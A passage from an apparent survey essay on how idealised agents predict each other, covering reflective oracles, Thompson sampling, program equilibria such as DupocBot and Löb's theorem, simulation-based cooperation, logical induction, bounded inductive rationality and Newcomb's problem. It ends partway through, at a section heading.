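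The agent is therefore a program that consults the oracle. Combined with a computable game, it forms an environment that other such agents already include among their hypotheses. Each agent's prior thus contains a grain of truth even though the other agents are equally powerful, and the agents need not share a prior. Leike and colleagues leave the proofs for multiplayer games to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

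They also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies immediately, so that Bayesian players of a known repeated game approach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, point out that the 2016 paper did not prove this. It did not construct the class of strategies the theorem requires, and wrongly claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

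The missing piece was a single strategy, computable with the oracle, that gives every other such strategy at least some fixed share of weight. A weighted average is the natural candidate, but updating it requires dividing by the probability it gave to the moves so far. With the simplicity-based weights that AIXI uses, a program may only be able to approximate that probability from below, and dividing by too small a number gives too large a result. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that queries the oracle for the program's own past forecasts and divides by those instead. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to players who each play a best response to the belief that their opponents follow this strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

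Foster and Young objected that players with slightly random payoffs almost never face an exact tie, and so almost never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can produce exact ties by how it divides the missing probability of programs that never stop. The second point explains how ties can arise within the framework, but the first excludes Foster and Young's case without answering it, so their result still stands for the players they describe.

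### Answers that settle at an unknown time

Leike and colleagues give a method for finding an oracle, which the fixed-point proof does not. Their method is a search that never ends, working from a list of all possible queries. At stage k, the search has provisional probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether anything they do contradicts the probabilities. If not, it refines the probabilities and adds the next query. If every refinement leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

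Since a reflective oracle exists, some path through the search never reaches a contradiction. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually stops changing.

Mathematicians call such an oracle *limit-computable*. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there is no way to compute how close the current guess is. Suppose M runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. Until the search has run M that long, answering no to "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than ½?" is consistent with its results so far. Then the answer has to change to yes. Leike and colleagues compare this to a program that gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

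No program can calculate a reflective oracle's odds to within ⅓, so a better search could not supply an error bound. Suppose one could. Then another program, T, could use it to calculate the odds that the oracle answers yes to "Does T output 1 with probability greater than ½?" and output 0 if the result was above ½ and 1 otherwise. T neither consults the oracle nor tosses a coin, so the question has a definite answer, which the oracle must always give. If T outputs 1, the oracle always says yes, so T calculates at least ⅔ and outputs 0. If T outputs 0, the oracle always says no, so T calculates at most ⅓ and outputs 1. L avoided this contradiction by consulting the oracle, whose answer could be random.

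### Whose oracle?

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle, which matters most when a game has several equilibria. Suppose A and B are trying to meet. Each gets 1 if both choose heads, ½ if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. If B chooses heads with probability b, A expects b from heads and (1 − b)/2 from tails, so he prefers heads when b is greater than ⅓. The same is true of B. The game has two equilibria in definite moves, one with both choosing heads and one with both choosing tails. (There is also a third, in which each chooses heads a third of the time.)

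One reflective oracle answers yes to both players, so both choose heads and each gets 1. Another answers no to both, so both choose tails and each gets ½. Each oracle's answers are correct given how the players respond to them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. Consistency alone therefore does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. That depends on the oracle, which the players do not choose.

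If A consults the first oracle and B the second, A chooses heads, B chooses tails, and both get nothing. Both oracles are still reflective, because each correctly predicts what the players would do if they both consulted it. Separate oracles would not cause this problem in matching pennies, where every reflective oracle leads each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

I think this is the most serious of the objections.

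Game theory assumes that players' beliefs about each other agree, without explaining how they came to agree. Assuming that agents share an oracle builds in the same agreement. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and concede that it is hard to justify. They suggest it is reasonable for an agent predicting itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

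Learning partly makes up for this. Whichever oracle A has, his hypotheses include every computable strategy, so he can learn to predict an opponent who uses no oracle. But if B's strategy depends on a different oracle, A's hypotheses may not include it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative oracle that answers questions about one Bayesian predictor, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult that same oracle. This also gives agents a grain of truth, but the predictor is built from a chosen prior, so agents who rely on it share a prior as well as an oracle.

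### Unlimited computation

No physical machine could contain a reflective oracle, so one may reasonably question its relevance to real agents. Fallenstein and colleagues answer that perfect reasoners are a useful first approximation, and that studying them inside an environment may help separate the difficulties of limited computing power from those of being part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant defend such idealisations similarly, comparing them to abstract models in computer science that help people understand a phenomenon even though nobody would run them. They add that whatever makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain.

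Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents predict each other's probabilities without contradiction, so the regress is not an objection to mutual prediction as such. This defence works less well for agents with deadlines. An oracle answers instantly, so Lewis and Richardson's question of who finishes calculating first does not arise. Approximating the oracle brings that question back, along with the problem of separate oracles. If A and B run the same search but A has to stop sooner, they may act on different provisional answers, and neither can tell whether the answers have settled.

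### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

A Bayesian player who does not know the game can do badly even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players, A and B, play matching pennies without knowing which game it is or that there is another player. A repeats heads, heads, tails, and B always plays heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins one third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other.

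They keep to these patterns because of what Leike and colleagues call dogmatic priors. Suppose B is 99% sure that if she ever plays tails, she will get nothing from then on. She gives the other 1% to a world in which A keeps repeating his pattern. As long as she plays heads, both hypotheses predict the same results, so her odds stay at 99 to 1. She expects an average of at most 0.01 per round if she plays tails, compared with the ⅓ she already gets, so she never plays tails, which is rational given her beliefs.

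In a known repeated game this cannot happen, because B knows that her moves cannot change the payoffs. For unknown games, Leike and colleagues replace the Bayesian strategy with Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on a randomly drawn hypothesis and then draws again. The length of each stretch depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, about half of the remaining value lies in the next seven rounds, and 99% in the next 44. The stretches grow so that each eventually covers nearly all of the remaining value.

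B now draws the harmless hypothesis once every hundred draws on average. When she does, she plays tails against A's heads, wins, and discards the hypothesis that tails is fatal. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the full class of hypotheses, then in any computable game, and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

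The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares an agent's prospects with the best it can still achieve from its current position. Suppose that playing tails really is fatal. B's odds stay at 99 to 1 while she plays heads, so she eventually draws the harmless hypothesis, plays tails and gets nothing from then on. Since every strategy would now earn her nothing, hers is optimal by the theorem's standard. The Bayesian B, who never plays tails, would have kept winning a third of the rounds.

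## Programs that read each other's code

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, agents with a reflective oracle defect because each holds the other's move fixed while comparing its own options. If the players instead submit programs that read each other's code before moving, each program's move can depend on the other's code, so a player choosing which program to submit can no longer treat the other's move as fixed.

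Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition for such games in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the usual payoffs for those moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. This involves no regress, because neither program has to predict what the other will do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

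With the payoffs in the earlier table, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, so he gets at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, even though both programs cooperate, which is never a best response in the original game.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The results can also be unfair. Suppose the program also checks whether it is playing as A or B. Against a copy of itself, it tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting if it is A, and always cooperates if it is B. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 B could get by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer,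 2024) states it as follows: any feasible payoffs can be achieved in some program equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

Reading each other's code doesn't change the players' equilibrium payoffs in matching pennies. Either player can submit a program that tosses a coin, and the opponent can't predict the toss by reading the program. Each player can therefore guarantee an average payoff of 0, and since the payoffs sum to 0, neither gets more in any equilibrium.

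Comparing texts is a very fragile way to cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that both programs defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The players must agree on every character in advance. The comparison also uses very little of the information in the code, which determines how a program behaves and therefore what matters to the other player.

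### Waiting for a proof

A more robust program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Bárász and colleagues published this program in 2014 under the name FairBot, and later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

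DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, provided the formal system proves only true statements. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. This is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at the first attempt.

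The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement that P has a proof in the system. Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

According to the theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

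For DupocBot, let P be "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

1. If P has a proof, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. So □P → P.
2. This follows from DupocBot's code alone, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Both copies find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

The third step is surprising, but the proof of Löb's theorem shows how the system reaches it without an endless regress. Gödel's methods allow a sentence S to refer to itself: "If S has a proof, then DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot." Suppose S has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that S has one. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself, so its search succeeds and it cooperates. Therefore, if S has a proof, DupocBot cooperates with itself, which is what S means. The system can carry out this reasoning, so S has a proof,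 and P does too.

Two agents that match the move they predict could consistently both cooperate or both defect. When both agents are DupocBot, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection. The pair is also an equilibrium, because a player facing DupocBot gets 3 if DupocBot cooperates, since the player must then be cooperating too, and at most 1 if DupocBot defects.

DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof of that cooperation, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system, one that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the always-defecting program cooperates,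 and a proof-searching opponent would then cooperate with that program. A proof that the opponent defects has to rule this out.

### Proofs of limited length

DupocBot as described is not strictly a program, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version, DupocBot(k), checks only proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects, even against itself. For it to cooperate with itself, the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees must fit within the limit.

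Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Critch proves that if f grows quickly enough, then:

If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, there is some threshold K such that it proves p(k) for every k > K.

The argument is the same as before, except that the length of each step now matters. Writing out the number k takes about log k characters, and having the system check its own proofs makes them longer. If checking a proof multiplies its length by no more than a constant, f only has to grow faster than log k. DupocBot(k) searches up to k characters, and k grows faster than log k, so two copies with a large enough limit cooperate.

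Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The two programs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, each searches further when the opponent's code is longer, and both limits are large enough. This holds even if the programs are written in different languages or styles.

The theorem proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so even a finite search may take too long to be practical. Critch has shown that both programs finish, but not that they finish before their moves are needed, so Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven applies here as well.

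### Opposite defaults

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) lists ten open problems about programs that read each other's code. Some concern the result of a single game, such as the one between DupocBot and CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodBot defects against itself, even though it sounds friendlier than DupocBot, because the argument from Löb's theorem also applies to it with cooperation and defection swapped.

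*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for a specific formal system. The system adds to Peano arithmetic two symbols for the moves and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa.

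Suppose DupocBot plays x against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays y. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns each program into the other, so CupodBot now plays the opposite of x against DupocBot. This is the same match with the players listed in reverse order, so CupodBot must still play y. The two programs therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so whatever the limit k, it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

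Both proof searches fail in this match. DupocBot finds no proof within its limit that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot therefore cooperates by default and DupocBot defects by default, even though each program has the other's complete code and enough logic to analyse it.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had expected this program to cooperate with one that always cooperates, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. Finding the proof makes it defect, which makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true. A proof of the conditional would therefore make the conditional true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The five-and-ten problem, about agents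 that prove things about their own choices, arises from the same feature of conditionals.

Because expert intuition is so unreliable here, it makes sense to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small core program verifies each step. AI models wrote most of the proofs' approximately 159,000 lines, but readers need to trust only Lean, an existing library of logic and ten definitions.

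The proofs settle the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with itself. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. For example, one program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot itself. Against DupocBot, it searches for such a proof, finds none, and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if there is a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of at most k characters fails. Otherwise it defects. A proof that the search fails would also give the proof system a surprisingly short proof that it contains no short contradictions, and logicians don't know whether it has one.

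### Simulating the partner

A program can also predict another by running it. If two programs always simulate each other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the simulated move.

When two copies meet, each simulation stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another simulation inside it. The probability that a chain continues for more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the average length is 1/ε. With ε = ⅓, the average is three runs, and fewer than 2% of chains go beyond ten. The innermost program always cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty.

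For this to be an equilibrium, neither player may gain by submitting a less cooperative program. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability p when it plays against Oesterheld's program. It has the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it cooperates with probability p there too. The simulation uses its own coin tosses, so A cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p,

independently of B's actual move. B's expected payoff is

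U(p) = 3pq + (1 − p)(5q + 1 − q).

If p = 1, then q = 1 and B gets 3. Subtracting U(p) from this gives

U(1) − U(p) = (1 − p)[(1 − 3ε) + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

If ε is at most ⅓, neither term in the square brackets is negative, so B gains nothing by lowering p. If ε is larger, B gains by lowering p slightly. With ε = ½, for instance, she can raise her payoff from 3 to 3.125 by cooperating only half the time.

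Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the nested simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. The numbers also match. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of the repeated game if each round counts at least ⅔ as much as the one before, and 1 − ε is ⅔ when ε is ⅓.

Because Oesterheld's program has a chance of cooperating outright, it does slightly worse than DupocBot against a program that always defects, averaging 1 − ε instead of 1. But it requires no logic and almost no understanding of its partner. Cooper and colleagues point out that it works against programs that are hard to interpret.

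Oesterheld's program also cooperates with DupocBot. It cooperates whenever DupocBot does, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program does. So if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with Oesterheld's program too, as long as PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with defectors a fraction ε of the time. The program that compares texts doesn't cooperate with any of them. Oesterheld finds these results reassuring, and I agree, because people can write programs that cooperate with each other without first agreeing on a method.

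In 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. This one-sided simulation does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If B can simulate A but A can't read B's program, B learns A's move and still does better by defecting. A has a reason to cooperate only if A can see that B's program will copy A's move.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Cooper and colleagues calculate that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below ½, this number exceeds one, so the simulations may multiply forever. A larger ε would stop them but make exploiting the program more tempting. If the programs could all read the same random numbers, they could stop at the same depth, but this requires a shared resource, as the reflective oracle did. Even with two players, Oesterheld's method reaches only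 some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

### Beliefs in place of code

Players often know something about an opponent's program without having its full text. In a case Oesterheld and colleagues studied in 2023, each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are. In a more general framework from Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over a known list of programs. A *transparency map* determines which belief each possible opponent produces. These maps range from ones that identify the opponent with certainty to ones that produce the same belief for every opponent.

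Their main theorem concerns what they call undetectable deviations. A player has these if, whatever program he submits, he could replace it with one that makes any move he likes without changing what the opponent's program observes. For example, both players have them if each program can read only the first hundred lines of the other and a later line can override those lines. Even if the first hundred lines look cooperative, they are no evidence that the program will cooperate. When both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria in which neither player randomizes over programs lead to exactly the same moves as the original game's equilibria in which neither randomizes over moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection.

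Between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on a list of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program considers every opponent that its belief allows and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call its caution. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. In one version of the experiment, the programs that are hard to tell apart are those that behave alike, and in the other they are those with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

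| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information. At a caution of 0.8, cooperation therefore required about 1.4 bits about behaviour or 1.7 bits about code.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. At or above the thresholds in the table, every population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

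These numbers depend on the list of programs and on the open question about proof lengths. The experiments assume that the disputed proofs don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 fully transparent populations reached full cooperation, and there was no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. The list also always included the true opponent, so the experiments assume the grain of truth that learners in repeated games struggle to obtain. I trust the theorem about undetectable deviations much more than any particular threshold.

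### Code that nobody can read, and code that nobody runs

The usual objection to this work is that real agents rarely have readable code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that a neural network's strategy consists of millions of numbers with no evident meaning, and that quite different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

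Rice's theorem seems to me a less serious difficulty than opacity. DupocBot doesn't need a method that works for every program, because it defects when it finds no proof. It therefore misses some chances to cooperate, but nobody can exploit it. However, if opacity prevents a program from ever finding a proof about a real opponent, it does no better than one that always defects. Simulation avoids this problem if the opponent's program can run in the time available.

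Lin and colleagues respond by building readable agents, whose strategies are ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and revises its own agent's code in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents collect food together. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had reported similar work slightly earlier. However, a language model's reading of a program is only approximate, so the method lacks the guarantee that makes DupocBot safe.

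A more basic problem is that an opponent may show one program and run another. Critch and colleagues apply their results to human institutions as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws. But their results assume full visibility into an institution's "true operating procedures", and companies don't always follow their bylaws. If B displays DupocBot's code but defects, A's DupocBot correctly proves that the displayed program would cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0. If such a switch is always possible and never visible, both players can defect undetected, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium left.

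Checks on what an opponent runs don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose B switches to a program that defects, and A fails to notice with probability s but otherwise discovers the switch in time and defects. B then gets 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s on average, compared with 3 for running the code she displayed, so she has no reason to switch if s is at most one half. If a player can inspect the opponent's machine, a fairly unreliable inspection could therefore be enough, assuming there is a fact about which program a physical machine is running. A player who sees only a file the opponent has sent can't make this check, and the file is little better evidence than a promise.

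## Predicting a computation too long to run

Suppose A has B's complete source code and has confirmed that her machine runs it. Her program takes a week to choose heads or tails, but A has to turn his penny within the hour. He has every fact that determines her move but doesn't know what it will be, so he needs to estimate the probability of heads. Proof-searching programs such as DupocBot are little help with this because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, they distinguish only between finding a proof in time and not finding one.

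### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways that someone who knows a computer's algorithm can still be unsure of its output. The output may depend on an input they haven't seen, such as a coin toss, which they can only learn by observation. Or the algorithm may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they could work out by thinking for longer. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

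Standard probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about the result of a fully specified computation. One of its laws is that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. If B's program plays heads, then "this program plays heads" follows from arithmetic, so an agent that is certain of arithmetic must be certain of B's move. An agent that obeys the laws of probability is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. The usual argument for obeying these laws is that a bookmaker can sell an agent that breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker can do the same to an agent that has not finished a calculation the bookmaker has finished, so by this standard every agent with limited time is irrational.

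An obvious repair is to treat unproved sentences like unobserved coin tosses and update on each theorem once it is proved. The result depends on the prior. A player who is certain that B chooses each move by tossing a fair coin learns nothing about her next move from her earlier ones, whether he watches them or calculates them from her code.

A prior that favours simple patterns, like AIXI's, would learn from her moves, but it has trouble with logic. Applied to a list of all sentences, it might update each day on another of the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prior probability of all the axioms so far must then shrink towards zero. Otherwise, a program could produce a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic by chance, which is impossible. Each updated probability is therefore a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, and nothing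 guarantees that the ratio stays reasonable.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction replaces the laws of probability with a weaker requirement. On day n, the reasoner posts a price ℙₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process keeps proving theorems, and by day n it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

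A trader is a rule that looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at today's prices. It is efficiently computable if working out its rule for day n takes time polynomial in n. To value a trader's holdings on a given day, consider every way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved by then. The trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor on any of these assignments, but has no ceiling. The criterion is then:

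A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose it has been proved that B plays either heads or tails, and shares in "B plays heads" and "B plays tails" each sell for 40 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, whichever she plays. If such prices kept recurring, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares by consistent truth assignments makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1, even if neither is ever proved.

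Prices and trades depend on each other, which allows a new version of the diagonal argument. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise, χ is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm considers more traders every day, limits each one's losses, merges their orders, and searches for prices at which the merged order can gain almost nothing.

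### Ahead of the proof

Suppose B's program needs 2ⁿ days to choose its move for round n, but always plays heads in even rounds for some reason that nobody has proved in general. Calculating her move for round 30 would take about three million years. Writing down the sentence "B plays heads in round 30" takes no time at all, and that is what matters. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if φ₁, φ₂, … is any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

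ℙₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least ε, and start again, with only one share at risk at any time.

This does not make A certain that B will never deviate. If the general statement "B plays heads in every even round" has no proof, its price always stays below some fixed value less than $1, even as the prices of new instances approach $1.

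If no method available to the traders can pick out rounds in which B is more likely to play heads, the price approaches her overall frequency of heads. Similarly, an inductor learns to assign a 10% probability to a remote digit of π being a 7, assuming such digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

Reasonable forecasts can look terrible afterwards. Suppose B plays the same side for one round, then for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a digit of π too remote for A to calculate determines the side for each block. If A has to forecast a whole block before learning any of B's moves in it, he should give heads a 50% chance in every round, and he may then see a billion heads in a row. The strongest guarantee against biased forecasts applies only when A learns the result of each forecast before making the next.

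All these guarantees concern the long run, and none gives a date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which its price will have passed a given level below $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence has a proof, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price passes each level by the calculated day. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence, and an unprovable sentence would eventually fail the price check because its price stays away from $1. But no program can decide provability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Logical induction gives no guarantee about how well A will predict an opponent it meets only once, tomorrow.

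Research on heuristic arguments takes a different approach, which might work better when agents meet only once. An inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whereas the estimators in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) revise their estimate of a number in response to arguments about it. Whether such estimators can be made precise is still an open question.

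### Two inductors playing matching pennies

Suppose two agents, A and B, play a long series of rounds. Each knows the other's code and plays a best response to the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to the other's next move. The inductor computes each day's probabilities in a finite number of steps, without running the opponent to the end, so there is no endless regress.

If A and B use the same market, the trading argument determines the prices. Suppose the price of "A plays heads" kept falling well below 50 cents. On those days B would expect tails and play heads. Traders would learn this and push the price of "B plays heads" towards $1, so A would play heads too. But then "A plays heads" would be true on the days its price was low, and traders could profit without limit by buying it. The same reasoning rules out every other lasting departure, so both prices approach 50 cents, as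 in the Nash equilibrium. Each move is still definite, since it depends on which side of 50 cents a price falls.

The argument no longer holds if A and B have separate markets, because traders in one may be unable to calculate the other's prices in time. A difference in speed then decides who wins. Suppose B's inductor guards only against very fast traders, so that traders in A's market can calculate her moves. A's forecasts become nearly certain and he wins almost every round. A now plays heads almost exactly when B's price for "A plays heads" is below 50 cents. This has the same form as the sentence χ, so her price settles at 50 cents. Her forecasts are well calibrated, but she loses nearly every round unless she tosses a coin whenever the price is close to 50 cents.

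### Hypotheses that keep their promises

To choose between two actions, an agent needs more than good forecasts, because it must know what would follow from each action. A market has little evidence against which to test its prices for an action the agent never takes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, therefore judge an agent only by rewards it has received.

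Their test case offers a choice between ½ for certain and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent cannot choose optimally here. If it knows it will take the certain ½, then the second option is worth 1 and it should take that instead, but if it knows it will take the second option, then that option is worth 0 and it should take the ½.

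In the theory, the agent faces one decision after another, with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises on those tests falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

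In the test case, consider the hypothesis "take the certain option and expect ½". That option always gives a reward of exactly ½, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent estimates at least ½, and its rewards have to match those estimates. The second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

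Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, makes the agent's choice and keeps the reward. Small allowances let poor hypotheses bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and no BRIA can run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers.

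When two BRIAs play each other, they can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. More generally, play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than that player could guarantee with a fixed move. This is a weak restriction. In matching pennies, any fixed move could lose every round, so the theory allows a pair in which one wins 99% of rounds forever.

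### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem about being predicted, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

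| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, and together they always hold $1,000 more than the one box alone. But people who take only one tend to leave rich, which is the argument for doing so. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box yields more on average when p exceeds 50.05%.

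A BRIA that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take one box if doing so always pays $1,000,000. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this agrees with evidential decision theory, in which an agent rates an action by the outcome it should expect after learning that it has taken that action.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

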